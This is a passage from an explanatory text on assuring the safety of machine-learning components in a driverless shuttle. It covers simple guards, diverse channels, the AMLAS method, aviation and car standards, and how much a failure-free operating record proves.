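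### Emergency braking and very narrow conditions

The other option is to give the guard a local model crude enough to build with conventional engineering. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a radar can measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and conventional software can apply the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider strong assurance feasible for such a device within a very narrow set of conditions, or "micro-ODD", such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour.

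Emergency braking protects against little besides rear-end collisions. In American Automobile Association tests cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. The tested systems met a voluntary standard that was lower than the one in a planned US rule. As of the 2025 revision of Bloomfield and Rushby's report, that rule was to make emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks by September 2029.

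Crude perception also causes false alarms, and the shuttle would have many. It takes about 2.2 seconds to stop from 20 km/h, and in that time someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers more than three metres. A guard that measures only distances cannot predict who will walk into the road, so it would have to brake whenever a person stood within about three metres of the shuttle's path. On an ordinary street with a pavement, the shuttle would hardly move. At 10 km/h the zone shrinks to just under two metres, which still includes most people on a narrow pavement. A learned component might distinguish someone waiting for a friend from someone about to cross, but the purpose of the guard is to avoid relying on that judgement.

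Bloomfield and Rushby take their remedy from nuclear power. A reactor's control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes gently when the plant nears the edge of its safe range. The limitation system almost certainly reduces emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, but the safety claim relies only on the shutdown system.

A driverless car could have a similar middle layer, which could also use AI. Suppose the main system identifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard cannot identify the object and will brake hard at the last moment. The middle layer also treats it as an unidentified obstacle, but detects it earlier and changes lanes. The assurance case needs to include only the claim that this layer reduces the demands on the emergency guard, and modest confidence in that claim is enough. If the layer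 fails, the emergency guard stops the car, which is unpleasant for the passengers. The designers still have to plan all the layers together, because the main system must sometimes give up a safe manoeuvre that would set off the emergency brakes.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to fit several guards and use each only in its own micro-ODD. In traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the brakes. On a highway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and only slow the vehicle. A selector then has to recognise which conditions apply and choose the guard, so it needs assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby expect its task to be simple enough for conventional software, or for a learned component modest enough to trust. The shuttle runs on a fixed route, so the selector might get most of the information it needs from the shuttle's position.

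Their main options compare as follows.

| Parts around the learned components | Can engineers assure the system's safety? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Everything depends on the AI |
| A written guard that uses the AI's local model | No | It misses whatever the AI's perception misses |
| The same guard, with two different perception systems feeding one local model | Weakly | Both systems may miss the same thing |
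| An emergency guard with its own simple sensing | Yes, for the hazards it covers | Frequent and harsh interventions |
| That emergency guard plus an AI safety layer | Yes, for the same hazards | The layers can obstruct each other |
| Several emergency guards, each for one micro-ODD | Yes, if the selector is also assured | The selector may choose the wrong guard |

Changing the task can do more than any of these refinements. The most drastic example is an isolated track for the shuttle, but railings along the busiest pavements would be cheaper. They would stop people from stepping in front of the bus from the side, so the guard could ignore everyone behind them and monitor only the road ahead. A maker has to consider such changes at the start, while the route and the service are still negotiable.

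### How much a second channel adds

Two of the options in the table use diversity, which means building components in different ways in the hope that they will fail on different occasions. Engineers call each component a channel and often measure its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails the next time it is called on. If two channels each have a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and fail independently, they fail together on average once in 100 million demands.

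It is doubtful that the two systems would fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite careful experiments showing that programs do not necessarily fail independently, even when separate teams write them, because some situations are harder to handle than others. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is difficult for almost any camera-based system to detect, so when one such system misses her, the other is more likely to miss her too.

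Suppose that all failures fall within the hardest 1 per cent of demands, where each channel fails one time in 100. Each channel's overall probability of failure on demand is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Both channels fail only if the demand is a hard one and each channel fails on it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. That is a hundred times the 1 in 100 million expected if the channels failed independently, yet the test results for each channel alone would look the same in either case.

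The general formula uses the difficulty of a demand, θ, meaning the chance that a channel fails on that particular demand. The average of θ over all demands is the pfd. If two separately built channels find the same demands equally difficult, then

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the example, the squared mean is 10⁻⁸ and the variance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁷. They add up to 10⁻⁶, so nearly all the risk comes from the variance. The variance would be zero, and the simple multiplication correct, only if every demand were equally difficult.

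When different demands are difficult for the two channels, the first term becomes the product of the two pfds, and the covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance. The covariance can be zero, or even negative if the demands that are hard for one channel are easy for the other. This is the best reason to pair a camera with a laser scanner. Darkness impairs only the camera, although thick fog impairs both.

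Engineers seldom know these difficulties well enough to calculate the covariance, and measuring it directly would mean waiting for joint failures. Littlewood and Rushby nevertheless think people have read the experiments too negatively. By 2012, Airbus aircraft with diverse flight control software had flown an enormous number of hours, apparently without a critical failure where the software was diverse. Diversity clearly helps on average, but an assessor needs a number for one particular system and can't get it from the experiments or the flight record.

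### A guard that is probably free of faults

A stronger claim is possible if one of the channels is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby's work began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either its primary or its secondary system could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software and was required to have a pfd no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and did much less, so it was simple enough that someone could claim its design had no faults.

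Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple channel "possibly perfect". They define a perfect channel as one that never suffers a critical failure from a design fault, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on the next demand, and pB the probability that the simple one is not perfect.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
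3. Assume the worst about an imperfect channel, namely that it fails every time the complex one does.
4. Whether the simple channel contains a fault is a fixed fact about it and does not change from one demand to the next. Knowing that it contains one therefore reveals nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on this demand.
5. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most pA × pB.

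Multiplication is now legitimate. Hard demands make the complex channel more likely to fail, but they cannot put a fault into the simple one.

This result matters for AI because the argument does not require anybody to understand the complex channel, which can be as opaque as a neural network if testing supports a modest figure for pA. The simple channel, however, must be one that somebody can seriously claim is perfect. A laser scanner with a short program may qualify. A guard that recognises pedestrians with a neural network does not, so its maker must again account for the covariance.

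Faults common to both channels set another limit. If the engineers misunderstood what the system must do, both channels may be wrong together. Littlewood and Rushby let C be the probability that such a fault exists, and assume that the system then certainly fails. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. With C at 10⁻⁵, pA at 10⁻³ and pB at 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total just over 10⁻⁵. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends that assessors accept no figure below 10⁻⁵ for common faults, so under that guidance better channels cannot bring the bound below 10⁻⁵.

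An assessor's figures for the two channels can also depend on each other. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail in testing may doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and so trust the simple channel less as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, because multiplying the probabilities deals with dependence between the channels' failures but not between the assessor's beliefs about them. One cautious answer, which Littlewood and Rushby take from later work, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85 per cent sure that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

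### False alarms, wrong limits and tasks without a limit

Every guard adds a hazard, because it can act when it should not. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset after detecting a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers considered such a rate physically implausible and took it as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, and they doubt that a guard of this type belonged there.

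Designers who try to prevent false alarms can make a system miss real problems. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of pumping could not send its commands. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both pumping computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby say a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That could have revealed the problem much earlier, with little risk of a false alarm.

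They conclude that a guard's limit should come from the claims in the safety case, not from the detailed software requirements, which may contain the very mistake the guard is meant to catch. They also warn that proving a guard's program perfect does not show how well its limit matches the danger. The shuttle's guard might have a flawless program that responds to anything the scanners detect and still miss a person lying in the road below the beams.

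The harm from a false alarm depends on what the guard does next. A false warning that sends pilots to a checklist does little harm. When a false alarm could cause an accident, Littlewood and Rushby want either a claim that the guard never raises one, with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, or enough testing to show that it would rarely do so. The shuttle's false alarms fall somewhere between these cases. A needless stop from 20 km/h may throw a standing passenger to the floor or surprise the driver behind, and if it happened every few minutes, the operator would be tempted to switch the guard off.

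The objection that crude guards cannot deal with all the ways in which accidents begin has a partial answer. Bloomfield and Rushby report the view that, by the last second before a collision, how the danger arose no longer matters because the vehicle can only brake or swerve. A small set of guards might then be enough, if engineers could show that the guards always trigger the right response. This argument helps with collisions, but it doesn't cover harms that have no such final moment.

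A guard also needs a limit that somebody can write down and a sensor can check, and some tasks have no such limit. A driverless taxi that blocks a fire engine may still be keeping its distance from everything around it. The usual fallback, stopping the taxi, may leave it where the fire crew need to pass. The considerate driving that the town expects of its shuttle has no obvious measurement either.

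Outside driving, the approach suits tasks in which checking an answer is easier than producing it. If an AI system writes a program or designs a part, conventional tools can verify the result regardless of how the system produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two cases where this might not work. An aircraft design with different left and right sides might be too unusual for the simulator that has to check it, and there may be no reliable way to analyze a proposed strategy for a real-world conflict. In such cases a maker has to rely partly on the AI itself or accept a weaker claim.

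### The shuttle's assurance case

On this view, the maker lets the learned component drive and brings back the first bus's equipment as a guard: two laser scanners, separate from the sensors that feed the learned component, and a short program with direct control of the brakes. The program no longer brakes for everything within ten metres. It checks the strip of road that the bus is about to cover and brakes when the remaining distance is only just enough to stop. The town puts up railings along the busy stretches, and the bus slows to 10 km/h everywhere else. The assurance case might look like this:

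- Top claim: within its ODD, the shuttle strikes a pedestrian at most once in ten million operating hours.
  - Subclaim A: a bus that always respected the guard's limit would stay within that rate.
    - Evidence: the hazard analysis, measurements of sight lines and walking speeds, a survey of the railings, and trials with people who are crouching, lying down or in wheelchairs.
  - Subclaim B: the guard enforces its limit whatever the learned component commands.
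    - Evidence: a mathematical proof about the guard's program, a demonstration that no command can delay or override its braking, and failure records for the scanners and brakes.
  - Subclaim C: the learned component would strike a pedestrian without the guard's help less than once in 10,000 hours.
    - Evidence: about 30,000 hours of supervised driving without such an event, which would support the figure with 95 per cent confidence if conditions stay the same.
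  - Subclaim D: the guard's braking adds no unacceptable risk.
    - Evidence: braking trials with standing passengers, and a count of needless stops on the route.
  - Subclaim E: the bus stays within its ODD and in the condition that the engineers assessed.
    - Evidence: tests of the function that halts the service in snow or fog, and maintenance records for the bus and the railings.

The calculation is much the same as for the first bus, except that it now includes the learned component. People who step out too close for any brake to help still account for 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the allowed 10⁻⁷ strikes per hour, and the failure of both scanners accounts for 10⁻⁸. For a system that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the learned component's failure rate by the probability that the guard is imperfect, then add a term for equipment that the two share. If the learned component's failure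 rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour and the assessor puts the chance of a fault in the guard's program at 1 in 10,000, they contribute 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ strikes per hour. That leaves 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the brakes and everything else.

The new figure is an average over the assessor's doubt about whether the program has a fault. The program most probably has none, in which case the learned component's mistakes never cause the bus to hit a pedestrian. But there is one chance in 10,000 that it has a fault, and the bus might then hit somebody as often as once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times the claimed rate. An assessor who wants to keep the failure rate and the confidence separate can instead say, with 99.99 per cent confidence, that this source contributes nothing to the failure rate.

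As with the first bus, subclaim A is the weakest and subclaim B much stronger, and neither depends on how the neural network works. Unlike the first bus, this one can steer round the parked van, because the scanners show that the space beside the van is clear. It still will not drive through the carrier bag. The learned component may recognise the bag from thirty metres away, but the guard does not rely on that recognition, so the bus can at most slow down early and wait for the bag to blow past.

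## The view that the learned component itself can be assured

The guarded shuttle waits for the carrier bag because its assurance case gives no reason to trust the learned component when it identifies the object as a bag. Supporters of what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective propose to justify some trust in the component itself by developing it under strict rules, testing it against explicit safety requirements and setting out the results in an argument.

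### Tasks without an adequate guard

For some tasks, nobody can build a simple guard. If a component reads X-rays for cancer, the only way to find out whether it has missed a tumour is to read the X-ray again, which takes a doctor or a second learned component. A guard that recognises pedestrians also needs a learned component, so even a designer who prefers guards may have to justify some trust in a learned component.

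Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, review the usual ways of avoiding this problem, using the example of an emergency braking system that perceives the road with machine learning. Handing control to the driver does not work, because the system has to act faster than a person can. Engineers can restrict what the AI does, or add a conventional safe channel and a monitor that switches to it. Rueß and Burton accept that such measures sometimes succeed, but only for a small class of systems in which learning adds a little to an ordinary automated function. Carmakers also try to collect every possible driving scenario, which would turn the open road into a "digital rail". This is expensive, and it is unclear how to tell when the collection is large enough. Rueß and Burton conclude that engineers should measure the uncertainty in the system's behaviour, reduce it to a tolerable level and manage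 it through a safety case.

In some tasks a learned component can achieve a tolerable failure rate, because the people who do the work now also make mistakes. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, reproduce results from a system that sorts patients with retinal disease by urgency. It classed urgent patients as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists who judged the same cases did so 20 times. A hospital could reasonably place some trust in such a system without requiring a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

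### AMLAS in six stages

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component itself. It is mainly for components that finish their training on labelled examples before they enter service. Each of its six stages has an argument pattern, a reusable template in Goal Structuring Notation that the developer fills in with the product's details.

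| Stage | Claim | How the pattern supports it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | One branch on development, one on deployment | Descriptions of the system, the component and the surroundings |
| Safety requirements | The trained model meets those requirements | Measurable versions of them are valid, and the model meets each one | Expert review, simulation |
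| Data management | The data are sufficient | The requirements on the data are adequate, and every data set meets them | Data log, validation results |
| Model learning | The development of the model was sufficient | The model passes internal tests, and its type, settings and development process suit the task | Test results, development log |
| Verification | The model meets each measurable requirement | Tests, mathematical proof or both, done independently of the developers | Verification results and log |
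| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system | It works once installed, and it stays safe in operation | Tests in realistic scenarios, log of expected errors |

Scoping starts from a requirement that does not mention machine learning. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a component must identify the pedestrians on or near a crossing, and locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres away. If a conventional part of the car provides a backup, the designers can set a less demanding requirement for the component. The pattern assumes that the designers chose the right requirements, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption.

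The second stage turns this requirement into something a developer can measure. The component might have to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place each one within five pixels of their true position, in all the lighting conditions of the route and whatever the person's pose. Reviewers then ask whether a component that met these figures would do what the original requirement intended. A single accuracy figure can be misleading because it counts all errors equally, even though reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more dangerous than reading it as 30.

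The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A check for completeness might list the conditions under which a car will see road signs. With 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. The check may show that the data contain no 40 mph sign seen early in the morning, in light rain and half hidden. The developer must then fill the gap or explain why it does no harm. Balance matters because a component can perform well on average but badly for some people. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting acute kidney failure for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men.

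The developers use one data set for training and a second for their own tests, which help them choose between candidate models. One candidate for the shuttle might be better at detecting children and another at detecting people in wheelchairs, and the maker has to record the reasons for its choice in the development log. A separate team keeps a third data set hidden from the developers and uses it in the verification stage to try to make the model fail. The team needs to look closely because a network can fail at isolated points. Hawkins and colleagues describe one that predicts stopping distances safely over a range of weather conditions except at three separate points. The testers would have to gather more data around each of them.

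Deployment covers how the system handles the errors the component still makes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80 per cent could take the majority result over a series of camera frames. If the detector is right on each of five frames 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But a person whose dark coat makes them hard to detect in one frame is likely to be hard to detect in the next. If the detector always gets all five frames right or all five wrong, the error rate stays at 20 per cent. Littlewood and Rushby described the same problem for diverse channels.

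A failure at any stage of AMLAS can send the developers back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking component and reports that the full process produces 34 items of evidence and documentation. AMLAS covers only the component. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places it inside a larger safety case, below an argument about the whole system that uses a companion method, SACE.

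### Aviation and car standards

Aviation standards call for engineers to trace each software requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but a learned component has no such lines. Two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

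The committee's main document, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, gives guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), a draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work programme, gives June 2027 as the target for a volume of supporting information and for a study of the gaps that remain for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. An aircraft maker in late 2026 therefore has no long record of use to show how well the guidelines work.

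The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, calls its approach "learning assurance" because it shifts scrutiny from lines of code to the data and the learning process. A 2026 EASA discussion paper lists the evidence EASA expects, including requirements, robustness tests, performance monitoring and controls on how the developer collects, selects and labels data. All of this evidence must connect to the aircraft's safety assessment. These expectations are close to those in AMLAS.

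The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported a three-month consultation and said the proposal would prepare the industry for rules on AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The shuttle goes beyond both because nobody is in charge of it. The framework is also generic, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build it into the rules for each area of aviation.

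ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to cars, is still provisional: a PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before it has a full standard. Nolte and colleagues found that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks a method for deriving a learned component's requirements. A carmaker could use the second stage of AMLAS to fill that gap.

### Adding up the failure probabilities

AMLAS does not prescribe how to estimate a failure rate from test results. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this for components that classify inputs. The method estimates the probability that the component misclassifies the next input it receives in service, which is closely related to the probability of failure on demand. To set a target for this probability, Dong and colleagues use hazard analysis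 to trace how a wrong label could lead to an accident, then use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to divide the tolerable accident probability among the components.

The method splits the range of possible inputs into small cells. If pᵢ is the share of inputs in service that fall into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the component misclassifies an input from that cell, then

probability of misclassification = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₘλₘ.

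Suppose the town asks for the shuttle to run in fog, which its ODD has excluded so far. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses three large cells, and each occasion when somebody is in the shuttle's way counts as one input.

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Probability of a miss | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dusk | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
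| Fog | 1% | 1 in 100 | 10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 100% | | 11.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The component misses about 1.2 people in 10,000, and 85 per cent of those misses occur in fog, although only 1 per cent of inputs are foggy. Cutting the daylight miss rate to a tenth would lower the overall miss rate by 7 per cent, while halving the miss rate in fog would lower it by 42 per cent. If fog becomes twice as common and daylight falls to 89 per cent of inputs, the overall miss rate rises to about 2.2 in 10,000, even though the component has not changed.

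The calculation also shows the value of a narrow ODD. Excluding fog lowers the figure to about 1.8 in 100,000. If someone is in the way twice an hour, the learned component would miss 3.6 times in 100,000 hours, well within the limit of one miss in 10,000 hours that the guarded shuttle's case sets for it. With fog included, it would exceed that limit.

Real cells have to be far smaller than these. Dong and colleagues test a cell by generating random inputs inside it, so they need to know the correct label for every input. They rely on the observation that, in real image collections, images with different correct labels always differ by at least some minimum amount in their pixels. Every input inside a small enough cell should therefore have the same correct label.

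Their simplest experiment uses points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. A plain average over the cells gives a failure probability of 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by use raises it to 0.49 per cent, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where many of the points lie.

However, the same classifier got 1.8 per cent of its ordinary test points wrong, more than three times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low average over the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. But if the test points represent the inputs in service, their error rate estimates the same quantity, and the method's figure may be too low. In a cell that contains no data, the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so a region where the classifier is consistently wrong would appear almost free of error. Dong and colleagues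 acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such regions exist. Their 97.5 per cent confidence bound, also 0.49 per cent to two figures, depends on the same assumption and so would not reveal the problem.

Images are harder still, because a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers and nobody can check every cell in a space of that size. In a simulated study of an underwater robot, Dong and colleagues used a second neural network to compress each picture to eight numbers, estimated how common each kind of picture was, and tested a random sample of cells. They list remaining difficulties, including learning these frequencies from sparse data and finding the correct labels. They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

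### Robustness, adversarial examples and interpretability

A component is robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer, but that answer can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that labels every input "dog" is perfectly robust and useless. Robustness can support a claim about reliability only if the tester also counts correct answers.

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often one that a person would not notice, that makes the component give a different answer. Rueß and Burton mention that some attacks change only a single pixel. A correct answer on a test image therefore does not guarantee correct answers on nearly identical images. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers trained in the ordinary way, the average failure rate in the cells around the images was higher than the error rate on the test images.

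Developers can make a component more robust by adding adversarial examples to its training data, but this may reduce its accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that this training raised the ordinary test error of a classifier of small photographs from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. On a wheeled robot that detects traffic signs, it lowered a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can make the component less reliable overall, even though it better resists small changes to its input.

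How much an adversarial example matters depends on who chooses the inputs. If it occurs by chance once in a billion images, it adds almost nothing to the weighted sum. But an attacker who can put the right sticker on a jacket can make that rare input appear every time, so the frequencies from normal use no longer apply. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that separate security and safety reviews can miss this risk. Security testers may look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither considers whether a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously.

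Mathematical proof works best on small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network that gives unmanned aircraft steering advice to prevent collisions. Researchers proved that its regions of advice are uniform and contain no inconsistent alerts. For a camera image, a typical proof shows that the answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 0.06 on the scale used. Hawkins and colleagues note that such a proof gives little indication of how the network will perform in rain. Rain changes many pixels by large amounts, and nobody has a formula that separates images of rain from all other images.

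Instead of seeking proof, a developer can estimate what proportion of small changes cause an error. Dong and colleagues take this approach, which suits accidental failures better than proof does because every practical application tolerates some risk. The developer still needs to know which changes occur on the street. As late as 2025, Kapusta and colleagues wrote that typically no formal theory guarantees how a modern machine-learning model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby mention proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" but consider them speculative.

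Interpretability, the attempt to make a component's reasoning understandable to people, supports a different kind of claim. The retinal disease system produces a map of the eye as an intermediate step. Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians this map without the diagnosis, to test whether they can follow it. If they can, that is evidence that a doctor can catch some of the system's mistakes, which is useful when a doctor has time to look. The shuttle has about two seconds and nobody on board to consult. Its engineers could still use interpretability during development, for example to find that the component recognises people partly by the pavement beneath them. They could then collect images of people in the road, but they could not estimate from one such fault how many others remain.

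### Good practice and a bound on failure

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work on more reliable AI but say that it "does not amount to assurance", because assurance requires a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. With the example figures in AMLAS, a developer could complete all six stages conscientiously and show that a component detects people with an accuracy of 0.93. If this means missing seven people in a hundred, and somebody is in the shuttle's way twice an hour, the component would miss a person about every seven hours, while the shuttle's claim allows one strike in ten million.

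This comparison is slightly unfair to Hawkins and colleagues, who chose the figures as illustrations and leave the designers of the whole system to decide what risk is acceptable. Still, any figure near the one claimed for the shuttle would be hard to support. Better data, independent testers and careful records make failure less likely, but nobody knows by how much.

Supporters can reply that certifiers also accept conventional software, such as the program in the first shuttle, without a numerical failure rate, because engineers developed and checked it in a disciplined way. The parallel is only partial, because certifiers had a proof of the first shuttle's program and long experience with readable software. They have neither a proof nor long experience for a camera network.

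Dong and colleagues have a better answer, since their method does produce a bound. It depends on assumptions that may be false, but the assumptions are explicit, and a reviewer who distrusts the assumed frequency of fog can change it and recalculate. The bound can be no more certain than the frequencies and labels used to calculate it. Testers can check the result against direct observation for failure rates around one in 10,000, but not for rates around one in 100 million, where reviewers would have to rely on the calculation alone.

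The critics' objection therefore holds against anyone who uses careful development to justify a claim of an extremely low failure rate. It is much weaker against a modest claim about a narrow task, and modest claims can be useful if designers build the system so that it doesn't depend on stronger ones.

### The shuttle's perception argument

The maker now wants the guarded shuttle to drive through the carrier bag, and could let the learned component overrule the guard whenever it reports a bag. But then a person mistaken for a bag would have no protection. People are in the way twice an hour, and the allowance for this hazard is 2 × 10⁻⁸ strikes per hour. The component must therefore make that mistake no more than once in 100 million encounters, a rate too low for any test to confirm.

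So the maker adds a written rule. The guard ignores an object only if both laser scanners measure it as less than 40 centimetres high and wide, and the component also labels it a bag. Almost nobody looks that small to a scanner. The exceptions might include a crawling baby or a toddler mostly hidden behind the bumper of a parked van. If they make up one encounter in 10,000, the component may mislabel one in 10,000 of them, because 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The multiplication does not assume independence, since the second figure refers only to people who already look small. The argument for the component follows the stages of AMLAS:

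- Claim: within its ODD, the shuttle strikes a person whom the component has mistaken for a bag at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour.
  - Subclaim A: the rate holds if the component mislabels at most one in 10,000 small-looking people.
    - Evidence: a count of people in the shuttle's way, and 15,000 hours of scanner records in which none of about 30,000 people measured less than 40 centimetres both ways.
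  - Subclaim B: the data cover the ways in which a person can look that small.
    - Evidence: the requirements on the data, and a check for missing combinations of posture, clothing, light and obstruction.
  - Subclaim C: the maker developed the component by a suitable process.
    - Evidence: internal test results and the development log.
  - Subclaim D: the component mislabels at most one in 10,000 small-looking people.
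    - Evidence: 30,000 cases that the developers never saw, in realistic proportions and without an error, and tests of small variations around each.
  - Subclaim E: the component performs as well on the bus as it did in the tests.
    - Evidence: trials on the route, a proof that the guard applies the size rule, and tests of the function that halts the service in fog.

The records in A and the tests in D each support their figure with about 95 per cent confidence. Adding the two 5 per cent doubts, as Littlewood and Rushby recommend, leaves about 90 per cent confidence in the product of the two figures. The new hazard uses two thirds of the 3 × 10⁻⁸ that the previous case left for the brakes and everything else, so the maker also needs better evidence about the brakes.

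Subclaim D is the weakest. The maker can't safely put real people in front of the shuttle 30,000 times, so most of the test cases will use dummies or simulation, and somebody has to show that the component responds to these as it would to real people. The mix of cases matters as much as their realism. Suppose that children in pale clothing, half hidden under a parked van, make up 1 per cent of small-looking people, and the component mislabels one in twenty of them. These children alone would account for five mistakes in every 10,000 cases, five times the limit, yet a test set without them could show no errors. Street records would be slow to reveal the omission, because at the assumed rate the shuttle meets a small-looking person once in 5,000 hours and one of these children once in 500,000 hours.

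## The view that confidence should come from controlled operation

A thousand buses would meet several of those half-hidden children every year, though a single bus might never meet one. Some engineers therefore want confidence to come from operation itself. The operator starts with a few buses, in conditions that limit the harm they can do, and adds more as the safe record lengthens. Opacity matters less here than in the other approaches, because counting accidents doesn't require understanding the neural network, but a safe record proves much less than most people assume.

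### What a failure-free record proves

The rule that a safe record alone gives only about even odds of an equally long safe future comes from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). It follows from a short calculation. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate r per hour, so that its chance of surviving n hours is e^(−rn). An assessor who knows nothing treats every value of r as equally plausible at the start. Averaging over all those values, and allowing for the n safe hours already seen, gives

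probability of another m safe hours = n / (n + m).

When m equals n, the answer is one half. For 95 per cent confidence that a future period will be safe, the safe past has to be 19 times as long.

Assessors more often want to know how long a test must last to support a stated hourly failure rate p. A system with a true rate of exactly p would survive n hours with probability e^(−pn). Assessors usually require a test long enough that such a system would pass only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, the number of failure-free hours needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than p.

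The shuttle's claim is 10⁻⁷ strikes per hour, and testing it would take 30 million hours without a strike. A fleet of 1,000 buses, each running 4,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years. At 3,000 hours a year, which leaves more time for repairs and inspections, the fleet would need ten. A single strike would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. A maker whose claim is exactly right would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing without a strike, and one whose buses are ten times safer than claimed would still fail about one time in four.

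The best-known calculation of this kind for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). Drivers in the United States were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a driverless car would have to travel 275 million miles without a death just to demonstrate that it is no worse than the average driver. For other targets, Kalra and Paddock calculated distances of hundreds of billions of miles, and they estimated that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to finish. According to Fortune (2016), the most that any developer had driven by then was about 1.3 million miles. Fleets have since grown a great deal, and Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, had passed 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. The formula still requires more miles for a car that is meant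 to be safer.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

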